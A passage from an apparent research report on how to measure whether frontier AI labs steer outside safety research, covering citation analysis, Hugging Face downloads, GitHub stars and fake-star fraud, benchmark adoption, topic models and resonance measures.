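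No published study of safety research seems to contain such a table. The Tracker's makers have already matched the text of about 2,300 safety papers with employers and funders, which would be a good start. They would have to add work from outside the three conferences, including the labs' blog posts and outsiders' replies to them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) shows one way to extend a corpus, adding safety papers from 35 labs and a set of individual researchers to an existing collection. The labs include Anthropic, Google Research and Meta as well as nonprofits such as Redwood Research. But like the bibliography of transformative AI safety, such a corpus will miss unaffiliated researchers, whose citations would be the most informative about the labs' reach.

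The study would also need each author's past employers, because a former Anthropic researcher at a university citing old colleagues isn't the same as a stranger citing them. It would have to separate citations that use the work from those that only mention it, at least in a hand-checked sample. It would also need dates to produce the table for each year.

Researchers could use yearly tables for each subject to see whether labs or outsiders took it up first. If labs cited outside papers on sycophancy before outsiders cited lab papers on it, the labs probably joined a subject that others had started.

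## Downloads, stars and reuse of datasets and benchmarks

Counts of downloads, stars and reuse come closer than citations to showing who uses a lab's datasets and benchmarks, because outsiders can use a dataset and cite something else, or cite the lab's paper without opening the data. Most of these counts are public and change daily, so they also respond to a release much sooner than citations do. But websites publish them mainly to help people choose software, and automated programs can raise them as easily as researchers can.

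### What each count records

| Count | What adds one to it |
| --- | --- |
| Hugging Face downloads | A request for a model's or dataset's files |
| GitHub stars | A user bookmarks a project |
| GitHub forks | A user makes a copy of a project to alter |
| Package installs | A computer fetches a code library from an index such as PyPI, the main one for the Python language |
| Derived models | Someone alters a model, uploads the result and names the original |
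| Papers reporting use | Researchers name a dataset or model among those they worked with |

Only the last two indicate anything about what people did with the artifact. People may star a repository because they admire it, plan to read the code later or want to do a friend a favour.

A model on Hugging Face usually consists of several files, so the site measures downloads by counting requests for one of them, by default a small settings file called config.json. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for that file counts as a download, including HEAD requests, which ask a server about a file without fetching it. Software often sends a HEAD request to check that a saved copy is up to date, so a researcher who downloaded a model in March could raise its count each time she opens it in June.

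Download counts can also be too low. A model can show no downloads at all if it lacks a file the site recognises, a common cause according to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* Tools for studying the inside of models may be especially prone to undercounting, because they don't always come in the usual model formats.

Hugging Face uses a different rule for datasets, counting everything that one IP address (the number identifying an internet connection) downloads within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Five students who share a university's connection might therefore count as one download, while a student whose script reloads the data every hour for a week would count as 168.

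Before September 2024, the site counted calls to its own Python function for loading datasets and left out manual downloads. The total for a dataset from 2022 therefore probably combines counts made under two rules, and a jump in late 2024 could come from the rule change alone.

All-time download totals can even fall. In the thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users reported daily drops in the totals for several models. The person who replied could not tell whether this was a bug or a correction, and advised treating the drops as revisions.

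Publishers on Hugging Face can get better download data than outsiders. The daily figures they can export include repeat downloads by the same user, but organisations on the Enterprise Plus plan can pay extra for anonymised records of each request and a count of unique downloaders. A frontier lab could therefore learn roughly how many people download its safety datasets, while outsiders studying its influence have only the public number.

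### Automated downloads, copies and bought stars

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to clean up the download figures. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used the site's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models had 2.2 billion downloads, 97.6% of the total.

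Even after this, a disproportionate number of downloads went to models from before 2023. Longpre and colleagues blame old software that keeps fetching models nobody is using. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads OPT-125M, a small Meta model, during its own tests. To remove such traffic, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time.

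That filter would be a poor choice for safety artifacts, although it makes sense for commercial models because a better model usually replaces them within a year. Interpretability researchers still experiment on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, because it is small and earlier work has described it in detail. The filter would discard all of their GPT-2 downloads, along with nearly all use of a preference dataset from 2022.

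Copies can also distort download counts. One of the most downloaded models in the study's all-time ranking is "yolo-world-mirror", with 2.4% of downloads, ahead of OpenAI's most downloaded model at 2.1%. It was uploaded by a user named Bingsu, and its name suggests that it is a copy of a model other people made. Some organisations copy an entire package index to their own servers, which adds a download to every library in it, however obscure.

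Suppose Google releases a model that 1,000 people download, and a volunteer group compresses it into a smaller version for laptops that 9,000 people download. Counting by account, Google has 1,000 downloads. Longpre and colleagues also offer a second method, which traces each altered model back to its original and credits the original's developer, giving Google 10,000. Both methods are reasonable, but the second depends on people naming the model they started from. If they name several, the researchers use only the first one listed.

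The main worry with GitHub stars is fraud. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for signs of it. They looked for accounts that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that kept starring the same projects within short periods, as they would if a seller controlled them.

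The researchers found about six million suspected fake stars among 326 million, and 18,617 projects that had probably run fake-star campaigns. By January 2025, 90% of those projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample, which supports the detection method. Most seem to have been malware disguised as pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats. In a sample of those still online, about one in six were AI projects, the largest group after spam, and many of these accompanied academic papers.

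Fake stars never made up more than about 1% of the stars given in a month, so they barely affect GitHub-wide totals. A small project's count is much easier to distort, because sellers offer stars in batches of 50 or 100. JailbreakBench, a widely cited outside benchmark for jailbreaks, had about 366 stars when researchers checked it for a 2026 study, so a batch of 100 would have raised its count by 27%. He et al. avoid naming individual projects, and nothing in their results points to safety benchmarks in particular.

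They also found that bought stars attracted real attention for less than two months. Among the published software packages they could link to projects with fake star campaigns, the median package had 380 stars and no other packages depending on it. Earlier studies of GitHub in general had found only a moderate correlation between stars and actual use.

### Thirty-one safety benchmarks

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* examines why people adopt some safety benchmarks more than others. It covers 31 benchmark papers on jailbreaks, prompt injection (text that misleads a model into following an attacker's instructions) and hallucination (false statements that sound correct). These papers were released between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and 1 November 2024, and 27 of them had public code. The control group is 382 other papers on the same subjects, taken from four reading lists on GitHub.

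Nobody keeps a central record of which benchmarks people run, so the researchers used citations and stars as substitutes. They removed self-citations and divided both counts by the number of days since release.

Two doctoral researchers also spent more than 220 hours trying to run the code. Only 39% of the benchmarks worked without changes, and another 29% worked after repairs. Getting an example to run took about two hours on average. The researchers sometimes repaired the same fault in different ways, so two papers that report results on a benchmark may have run different versions of it. Counts of papers that use a dataset don't distinguish between these versions.

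The researchers compared stars with citations using Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two counts rank the same items. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Stars per day and citations per day had a correlation of 0.47. With only 27 projects, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7, but the two counts are very unlikely to be interchangeable. The comparison with the control group also suggests this, since benchmarks tended to have more stars than other papers but no more citations.

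A benchmark's citation count was most strongly linked to its authors' prominence, which the researchers measured by the highest h-index among each paper's authors. The h-index is calculated like the h5-index but over a person's whole career. The correlation was 0.73, and even with 31 papers the true figure is probably above 0.5. The person with the highest h-index is often a supervisor, so this doesn't show that the lead author's reputation matters. Prominent people may attract more attention or do better work, and the researchers say they can't separate the two explanations. If a lab employs many well-known scientists, its influence could therefore come from their reputation or from the quality of their work.

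Benchmarks with code that ran had significantly more citations per day than those with no accessible code (*p* = 0.004). Only 10% of the benchmarks had code that failed, too few to establish whether working code attracts more citations than broken code. Teams that release working code may also be more careful or better funded, which could explain the difference. Measures of coding style and upkeep were not significantly related to adoption.

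Industry involvement made no detectable difference to citations per day (*p* = 0.834), but a sample of 31 benchmarks can rule out only a very large effect. The test is most sensitive if half of the benchmarks had a company among their authors. Even then, it would reliably detect an advantage only if a randomly chosen benchmark from that half had more citations per day than one from the other half at least about four times in five. The two groups were almost level in this sample, but with an even split the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%, and with a less even split the range would be wider.

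The researchers stress that the 31 benchmarks are all those that met their criteria, not a sample of a larger set. That is fair for describing those three subjects in those two years, but the data can't establish whether a company's name helps safety benchmarks in general. The industry category also includes any company, so the result is weak evidence about frontier labs.

In a survey of 42 safety researchers, four mentioned blog posts from major labs such as OpenAI or Anthropic when answering an open question about what else affects a benchmark's visibility. Four is a small number, but they mentioned labs unprompted. If they are right, a lab can make an outside group's benchmark popular, and the benchmark's stars and citations will all be credited to the outside group.

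Of the 27 projects, 21 (78%) used OpenAI's Python library, which lets a program send questions to the company's models. Six of the benchmarks had faults related to changes in how the library worked in version 1.0. By this measure, outside safety research depends heavily on a lab's software, though the library is a general product and researchers may use it because they want to test the models that most people use. Similarly, the school mathematics problems in *ThinkSafe* are an OpenAI release that safety researchers use for convenience.

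### Who supplies the models that others build on

Outside researchers also need models they can modify or examine internally, which Anthropic has never offered and OpenAI has offered only occasionally. The table gives the share of downloads by type of developer, from Longpre and colleagues' data, and shows how the supply of open models has changed.

| Developer | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
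| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Nonprofits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share then fell sharply, first as hobbyists began adapting image generators such as Stable Diffusion and later as Chinese companies released strong language models. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, neither Google nor OpenAI was among the ten most downloaded developers, while DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models together had 14% of downloads.

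Groups that mainly repackage other people's models had over 22%. Some of what they repackage comes from the labs, so counting only the labs' own accounts understates their reach.

The first version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes these shares as market power. A later version, under review at a journal, calls them "usage share" and says that downloads don't directly measure deployment or revenue. It also repeats the analysis with a six-month limit and with no limit, instead of the one-year limit. Concentration falls and then rises again in 2025 in both cases, although the figures without a limit give too much weight to old models.

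Hugging Face's update on its own platform (2026) counts derived models, which are better evidence of reuse than downloads because making one takes work. The Qwen family had more than 113,000 derived models, or over 200,000 counting every model tagged Qwen. Alibaba had more than Google and Meta combined. Interest in a new open model peaked almost immediately after release and lasted about six weeks on average, so counts taken a few months apart can give very different impressions.

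Two other figures in the update conflict with the study by Longpre and colleagues. The update attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most downloaded models, but in the study that share belongs to 2,875 models, found by taking the top 200 in each of 265 weeks. The update also credits Chinese models with 41% of downloads in the past year, whereas the study gives 17.1% for models created in the year to August 2025. Hugging Face doesn't explain its method. Crediting repackaged models to their original developers might account for part of the gap, and the periods are probably different.

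These figures don't separate safety researchers from the millions of other people who download models. If safety researchers follow the general pattern, much of the outside research on models' inner workings now uses Chinese models, and the frontier labs have less influence through model weights than their fame suggests. But safety researchers may well differ. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope tools work only on Gemma models, which gives researchers who study models' inner workings a reason to choose Gemma that most users don't have.

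### Who supplies the datasets

Companies have held nearly all the best scores on well-known benchmarks in recent years, but the people who make a benchmark decide what everyone else competes at. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied who those people were between 2015 and 2020. They used data from Papers With Code, a site where volunteers and software at Meta linked papers to the datasets they used. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* used the same site to match papers with code. Meta closed the site in 2025, so both studies will be hard to extend.

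The site often credited a paper with using a dataset just because the dataset's name appeared several times. Koch and colleagues therefore discarded cases in which the paper and the dataset had no task in common, such as translation or face recognition. For each task, they then measured how evenly researchers spread their work across datasets, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

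*G* = (sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all pairs) / (2*n*² × average of *x*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the number of papers using dataset *i*, and *n* is the number of datasets. The sum counts each pair in both orders. The researchers multiplied the result by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct for small samples. The coefficient is 0 if papers use all datasets equally and approaches 1 if they all use the same one.

Suppose a task has four datasets, one used in 70 papers and the others in ten each. *G* is 360 / 800, or 0.45, and the correction raises it to 0.60. The median for all tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that *G* had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though it rose less in research on language.

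They also credited each dataset to its last author's institution and found that the dominant datasets came from "a small number of elite institutions". This is useful history, but it describes machine learning before most safety benchmarks existed.

Another of their results is more relevant to steering. In most tasks, the majority of papers used datasets that someone had created for a different task. ImageNet, for example, was meant for labelling photographs, but researchers now regularly use it to test programs that generate images. People who use a dataset haven't necessarily taken up the question it was designed to answer. Koch and colleagues measured this with a simple ratio:

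adoption proportion = papers using datasets from other tasks / all papers using datasets

The same approach would work for the labs' safety data. In 2022, Anthropic released a large set of paired chatbot answers, marking the one a person preferred in each pair, to help train models to be helpful and harmless. An outside group that uses these pairs to study harmlessness is at least working on Anthropic's question. Another group might use them only because it needs some preferences to test a faster training method. Researchers could read a few hundred papers that use the data and report how many use it for each purpose.

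### Safety artifacts from labs and outsiders

The table lists some well-known safety artifacts, where to find public counts of their use, and the main problem with each count. The first three artifacts came from labs and the rest from outsiders.

| Artifact | Maker | Public counts | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful-and-harmless preference data (2022) | Anthropic | Hugging Face downloads, GitHub stars | Counting rule changed in 2024; others have uploaded edited copies |
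| Gemma Scope (2024) and Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Google DeepMind | Hugging Face downloads | Count depends on which file the site tracks |
| Petri (2025) | Anthropic; Meridian Labs since May 2026 | GitHub stars and forks | Changed owner |
| TransformerLens (2022) | Neel Nanda and other contributors | GitHub stars, package installs | Installs include automated tests |
| HarmBench (2024) | Center for AI Safety and university researchers | GitHub stars; downloads of its scoring model | Other benchmarks reuse its test requests |
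| JailbreakBench (2024) | Mostly university researchers | GitHub stars and forks | Spread over two projects |
| Inspect (2024) | UK AI Security Institute | GitHub stars, package installs | Other tools install it automatically |

The studies above give dated counts for only one of the seven artifacts, JailbreakBench. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) reports about 366 stars and 59 forks for its main project, and 68 stars and eight forks for a companion project that stores successful jailbreaks. The paper adds that probably many more people have copied or viewed the material, but that nobody can track how many. Without same-day totals for the other six, there is no basis for saying whether lab or outside artifacts are more widely used.

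The totals would be easy to collect but hard to compare. The main count for Anthropic's preference dataset is Hugging Face downloads, while for TransformerLens, a code library for interpretability, it is package installs. GitHub stars are the closest to a common measure. They suit Petri, Inspect and the two benchmarks, which people get mainly as code, but are least useful for Gemma Scope, which people get from Hugging Face. The artifacts also differ in age by up to three years, and dividing each total by days since release would favour the newest if interest in them fades as quickly as it does for open models.

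Citations wouldn't solve this. *LAND* (2026), a study of datasets for neuromorphic engineering (hardware modelled on the brain), notes that some papers introduce a dataset only as a secondary contribution, so people may cite the paper for something else. Anthropic released its preference data with a paper on how it trained its chatbot, and many of the paper's citations are probably about the training. Citations can also undercount the use of a dataset. JailbreakBench took some of its harmful requests from earlier collections, including HarmBench, so researchers can run HarmBench's requests while citing only JailbreakBench.

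Using one artifact can also raise the count for another. Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, is built on the British government's Inspect, so anyone who installs Petri also installs Inspect. Inspect's install count therefore includes some people who wanted only Petri, and Petri's success is partly due to a tool released outside the lab. Similarly, a student who uses TransformerLens to open GPT-2 raises the download count of an OpenAI model.

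Whether an artifact counts as lab or outside work can depend on the date used for its author's affiliation. TransformerLens counts as outside work because Nanda was not at a lab when he created it, but he had earlier worked on interpretability at Anthropic and later joined Google DeepMind. People who learn interpretability with the library may be picking up ideas that he first worked on at a lab.

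## Topic models and the timing of new research subjects

A topic model can detect the growth of a subject even when the researchers moving to it don't cite a lab's work or download its data. Publication dates may then show whether labs or outsiders published on it first.

### From abstracts to subjects

Older topic models count words. A common example, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats a subject as a set of words that often occur together and an abstract as a mixture of subjects, such as 60% jailbreaks and 40% medical chatbots. Newer topic models start from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

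Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, used embeddings to sort 36,113 papers submitted to the ICLR conference from 2017 to 2025, including rejected ones. The procedure is typical:

1. A language model turns each title and abstract into an embedding, in this case 1,024 numbers long.
2. A program compresses each embedding, here to 50 numbers, because groups are hard to find among so many dimensions.
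3. A clustering program looks for dense groups of papers. Huang set the minimum size at 50 papers and got 113 groups.
4. Someone names each group, usually from its most distinctive words or a few typical papers.
5. For each year, the researcher divides the number of papers in a group by the number in the whole corpus, which gives the subject's share.

The clustering program left 12,102 papers, a third of the total, outside every group. This could hide a subject's earliest papers, which matter most for timing. Huang clustered the papers from all nine years together, so if a subject became popular later, its early papers should be grouped with the later ones. But a subject that began in 2025 might not yet have the 50 papers needed to form a group.

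The alternative to a topic model is to write the list of subjects first and have a person or a language model sort papers into it, as the AI Safety Research Tracker does with its 17 subdomains and Strauss and colleagues do with their eight categories. Fixed categories mean much the same thing every year, and they can show that nobody is working on a subject. A topic model can't, because a subject without papers has no words to group. But a fixed list leaves out any subject that nobody thought of when writing it. If outsiders began to study whether models admit their mistakes, the Tracker's classifier would probably put their papers under alignment training, and the results would show no new subject.

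### How the choices change the result

In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues embedded articles on AI alignment and sorted them with k-means clustering, which requires the researcher to choose the number of groups. They chose five and acknowledged that the choice was partly subjective. They also named the groups by hand, and the names in the main text differ from those in the appendix.

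The number of groups in a topic model greatly affects whether it can detect influence. If the number of papers a year on AI models that admit mistakes rises from 40 to 120 after a lab's release, a fine-grained topic model would show that subject tripling. A topic model with five groups might put those papers in a group of 1,000, which would grow by only 8%.

The way papers are labelled can reverse a trend. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), interpretability and other work on understanding models falls from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rise from 18% to 60%. In the Tracker, by contrast, interpretability overtook adversarial robustness. Whether Anthropic appears to have drawn outsiders into interpretability could therefore depend on which count is used.

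The two counts probably differ in what they include. The Tracker excludes explainable AI from safety, while the category in *Whose Safety?* covers understanding models in general. The early years also contain few papers, and *Whose Safety?* marks the shares for any year with fewer than 50 as unstable. Because the field as a whole has grown so quickly, a share can fall while the number of papers rises.

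Embeddings may also be too coarse to show that two papers pursue the same question. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026) tested four embedding models on a pool of 200,000 papers. For each paper, it checked whether the ten nearest papers belonged to the same community, a group of papers closely linked by citations. The embeddings did reasonably well at finding papers from the same sub-field, but only 15% to 21% of the nearest papers shared the original paper's research agenda. The test was strict because it divided research into 328,738 agendas, and papers in neighbouring agendas might still address much the same question. Even so, a growing cluster of papers on interpretability is weak evidence that outsiders have taken up any particular lab's question about it.

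### Did AI research narrow?

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) used a topic model to study whether AI researchers were converging on fewer subjects and whether companies contributed to this. They first circulated the study in 2020 and revised it in January 2022. It covers arXiv papers only up to August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so the results describe an earlier period of AI research.

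Their model links words that occur in the same abstracts and looks for closely connected groups, which means it sets the number of subjects itself. It found 750. The researchers discarded 193 of these, mostly collections of generic academic phrases, and measured the diversity of the rest in three ways:

- **Balance** depends only on how evenly papers are spread across subjects.
- **Weitzman diversity** depends only on how different the subjects are from one another, even if some have hardly any papers.
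- **Rao–Stirling diversity** combines the two.

Rao–Stirling diversity = sum over pairs of subjects of (*p*ᵢ × *p*ⱼ × *d*ᵢⱼ)

Here *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the two subjects' shares of the papers, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them, which is large if they rarely occur in the same abstract. Suppose a field has two subjects, each with half the papers. If the distance between them is 0.2, the diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.05. If the distance is 0.8, the diversity is 0.2, although the balance is the same. If one of these distant subjects then shrinks to 10% of the papers, diversity falls to 0.072, but the Weitzman measure doesn't change.

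Two measures of the diversity of AI research, balance and Rao–Stirling, rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in about 2017. A third, the Weitzman measure, mostly levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues then repeated the analysis with a broader definition of AI, with LDA in place of their own model, and with an equal number of papers from each year. They ran each version twenty times with between 200 and 400 subjects, and the overall pattern was similar. The number of subjects therefore seems to matter less for measuring the diversity of a whole field than for measuring the growth of a single subject. The evidence that research had stopped broadening was stronger than the evidence that it had begun to narrow.

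The comparison between companies and everyone else used repeated random samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015. Papers with a company author were less diverse on every measure. The difference was less consistent between individual organisations. Among 188 organisations that published a lot of AI research, the basic comparison, adjusted for how much each one published, showed companies to be clearly less diverse in only two of nine versions of the measures.

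The organisations with the narrowest research included Google and Microsoft, as well as MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, which are among the universities that co-author papers with companies most often. Companies may have drawn these universities towards the companies' subjects, or chosen partners who were already working on them.

Papers with a company author averaged 26.5 citations, compared with 13.6 for the rest, though the medians were only one and zero. After adjusting for a paper's age and the size of the collaboration, company papers had about 2.5 times as many citations, or about 2.1 times after also adjusting for subject. The companies' preference for popular subjects therefore explains only a small part of their lead, which Strauss and colleagues could not fully separate from subject choice in their totals for safety papers.

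Klinger and colleagues conclude that company research "could steer the evolution of the field" towards the companies' narrow interests. They acknowledge that they assumed this influence rather than tested it, and suggest checking whether organisations that cite companies or work with them later change their research subjects.

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole analysis on newer papers, but recent studies also suggest that AI research is concentrating on fewer subjects. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found that researchers had concentrated on fewer dominant themes than in 2017–2020. The change was clearest at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, where the five largest subjects made up a growing share of papers. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) suggests that the rise of deep learning may have overshadowed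 other subjects. Neither result shows who caused the concentration.

### Maps of safety research

*Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* gives the most detailed account of what the labs themselves study. Oscar Delaney and two colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, collected 80 papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published from January 2022 to July 2024. They had already chosen eleven research approaches after reading research agendas and consulting experts, and they assigned each paper to the approach that fitted best.

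| Approach | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous abilities) | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
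| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

The first two approaches account for 50 of the 80 papers. The smaller figures are fragile, because one more paper would double the count for model organisms. The researchers issued a corrected version because faulty code had excluded some relevant papers from the original. They also left out research that labs shared only in forms other than papers, such as blog posts, or never published.

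The two empty rows show why fixed categories are useful. The map's makers found no lab papers on multi-agent safety or the control of untrusted AI, but they reported that universities and civil society groups were already exploring both subjects. If labs later publish more on these subjects, their papers will follow outside work.

The map was also meant to help funders avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway. A funder using it this way would direct outsiders away from the labs' favourite subjects and towards model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, which the researchers expected companies to neglect. The labs would then have changed what outsiders study, but someone checking whether outsiders follow the labs would see no effect, or would even see outsiders moving away from the labs' subjects.

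In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh compared 1,780 AI safety papers with 1,775 papers from two AI ethics conferences. They began with a topic model but used it only for exploration. They then wrote their own categories, revised them over three rounds, and annotated the papers by hand. They ended up with 56 kinds of risk for safety research and 60 for ethics.

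They found that safety and ethics researchers both study interpretability, misuse, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Circuit analysis and most other mechanistic interpretability methods, however, appeared almost only in the safety papers. Anthropic's enthusiasm for these methods may have spread elsewhere, but it had not spread far into the ethics conferences by July 2025.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the papers and score how far each one engaged with the other field. About 95% of the papers barely engaged with it. The researchers' own scores initially agreed only moderately with the model's. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for the integration of ideas. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores when convinced.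 Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but some of the increase came from the researchers deferring to the model, so the initial figures are a better test of its reliability.

The study can't establish how much the labs influence other safety researchers. Part of its safety corpus comes from chosen labs and individuals, so the subjects they prefer will look prominent whether or not anyone else has adopted them. However, the researchers used embeddings to measure how similar the safety and ethics papers of each year were, and this method could be adapted to compare lab papers with outside safety papers from one year to the next. If outsiders were following the labs, outside papers should resemble the previous year's lab papers more than lab papers resemble the previous year's outside papers.

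### Who reached a subject first

If the labs steer outside research, a subject's share of outside papers should rise after the labs take it up. Huang uses a simple measure of such growth:

growth ratio = (average share in the three years after a paper) / (average share in the two years before it)

Suppose that papers on whether models admit mistakes make up 0.4% and 0.6% of outside safety work in the two years before a lab's release, and 1%, 1.5% and 2% in the three years after it. The average share rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, a ratio of 3. Huang calls a paper a "topic initiator" if this ratio is at least 2, and 3,063 of the ICLR papers qualified.

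The ratio depends only on a paper's subject and year, so papers that share both get the same score. The lab's paper on the hypothetical Concede dataset and the Lisbon researcher's paper, begun before the release, would both be topic initiators. Huang reports that the subjects of topic initiators grew 7.55-fold relative to those of other papers from the same years. But the definition guarantees some growth, since a paper qualifies only if its subject at least doubled its share.

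Huang has a separate category for simultaneous discoveries, in which several papers from the same period present related ideas and none deserves sole credit for the breakthrough. Such discoveries may be common in safety research, where people read the same forums and test the same models.

Yearly data on the labs are also sparse. The three labs' papers in the Tracker average fewer than two per subdomain per year across 17 subdomains and eight years, so one early paper by a single lab employee could determine whether the labs are counted as first. Adding the labs' blog posts and preprints would help.

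Including blog posts in the corpus would give more accurate dates. Suppose a lab describes an experiment on its blog in March 2025, an outside group responds with a conference paper that December, and the lab's own paper appears at a conference in 2026. In a corpus of only conference papers, the outside group would seem to have studied the subject first.

Gaps in the data can also look like changes in interest. Kirchner and colleagues found that alignment research was growing quickly, but their data contain a false drop after 2019 caused by how they collected the articles. If a lab had released something important in 2019, a reader might have wrongly concluded that the release drove people away from the field.

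### Wording that lasts

A different approach looks for papers that introduce something new and are followed by others like them. In 2010, Gerrish and Blei proposed an early version for scientific papers that counts a document as influential if later documents on its subject move towards its wording. *Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution* (Barron, Huang and colleagues, 2017) developed a simpler measure called resonance, using about 45,000 speeches from the Revolution's first parliament. It used LDA to describe each speech as a mixture of 100 subjects.

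They measured how surprising one speech was to a reader who expected another, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The same formulas work for papers:

surprise = sum over subjects of *p* × log₂(*p* / *q*)

novelty = average surprise compared with the *w* papers before

transience = average surprise compared with the *w* papers after

resonance = novelty − transience

Here *p* is a subject's share of the paper being measured, *q* is its share of the comparison paper, and *w* is the number of papers to look back or ahead. A paper has high resonance if it differs a lot from earlier papers and much less from later ones.

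Suppose a lab publishes a paper on models that admit mistakes. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that all earlier papers have the same mixture of subjects and that all later papers share a different one.

| Subject | Earlier papers | Lab's paper | Later papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admitting mistakes | 12.5% | 50% | 25% |
| Jailbreaks | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Interpretability | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
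| Everything else | 50% | 25% | 50% |

The paper's novelty is 1 + 0 − 0.125 − 0.25, or 0.625. Its transience is 0.5 + 0 + 0 − 0.25, or 0.25. Its resonance is the difference, 0.375, so later papers kept some of what was new about it. If they had returned to the earlier topic mixture, its resonance would have been zero.

Barron and colleagues found that new patterns of speech lasted more often than expected if the parliament had no preference for novelty. The radicals Robespierre and Pétion had the highest average resonance. But the researchers stress that they measured the spread of word patterns, not the ideas behind them. The same caution applies to papers, because a lab's resonance also rises when outsiders adopt only its vocabulary.

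The parliament's committees may be the closest parallel to the labs. They developed proposals in private, then brought them to the full parliament. When they introduced new business, their speeches were very novel but had less resonance than other speeches of similar novelty. From about the end of October 1790, this gap in resonance was especially large for the most novel proposals, which the parliament increasingly accepted with little discussion. The committees' resonance was low because they had become powerful, not because the deputies ignored them.

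A lab could also have low resonance because it is influential. If it studied a question so thoroughly that outsiders saw nothing left to do, few later papers would resemble its own. The researcher in Nairobi dropped his project after seeing that a lab had already done it, and his decision would lower that lab's score.

The choice of the window *w* also matters. Barron and colleagues found that the advantage for new patterns lasted about a day, because deputies could reply within minutes. Outside researchers need months to run experiments and write them up, so *w* has to be much longer, which leaves more time for other events to change what people study.

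Resonance has the same difficulty assigning credit as Huang's ratio does. An outsider's paper with the same mixture of subjects, posted in the same week as the lab's, would get a nearly identical score. An outsider who published on the subject a year earlier might score lower if interest grew only later, even if the lab took the idea from her.

Shared causes are harder to deal with. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) used a language model to group AI papers from 2020 to 2025 and found the steepest growth in safety and robustness, so almost any safety subject that a lab took up in those years would have gained papers afterwards. The number of safety papers in the Tracker rose more than sevenfold between 2023 and 2025, so a subject with a constant share of the field would have grown as much without a lab's help.

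Using shares removes the effect of this general growth, but not of causes that favour particular subjects. *Whose Safety?* links the growth of red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards to the spread of chat models. Once people could talk to a capable model, they could also try to break it, so researchers inside and outside the labs had the same reason to start this work at the same time. The release of a powerful open model can have a similar effect on interpretability, because anyone can then look inside it.

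For chat models, the shared cause came from a frontier lab. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT probably led many outsiders to study jailbreaks, and on a broad definition of steering the company would deserve some credit for that. But this influence came from a product, so attributing it to OpenAI's safety papers would overstate their effect.

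## Testing whether releases change what outsiders study

Outside research on a subject the labs have written about could grow for reasons other than a safety paper or tool, and ChatGPT is only one of them. The table lists six such explanations, each with an observation that would point to it rather than to the influence of a release.

| Explanation | How it would work | Observation that would point to it |
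| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | Outsiders cite the lab's paper because it is the best one on a subject they had already chosen | Citations move to the lab's paper from others on the subject, but the subject grows no faster |
| Fame | Outsiders cite the lab because readers and reviewers know its name | Most citations come from people who already worked on the subject |
| Job moves | Former lab staff take their questions to universities | The growth disappears without papers by former lab staff and their co-authors |
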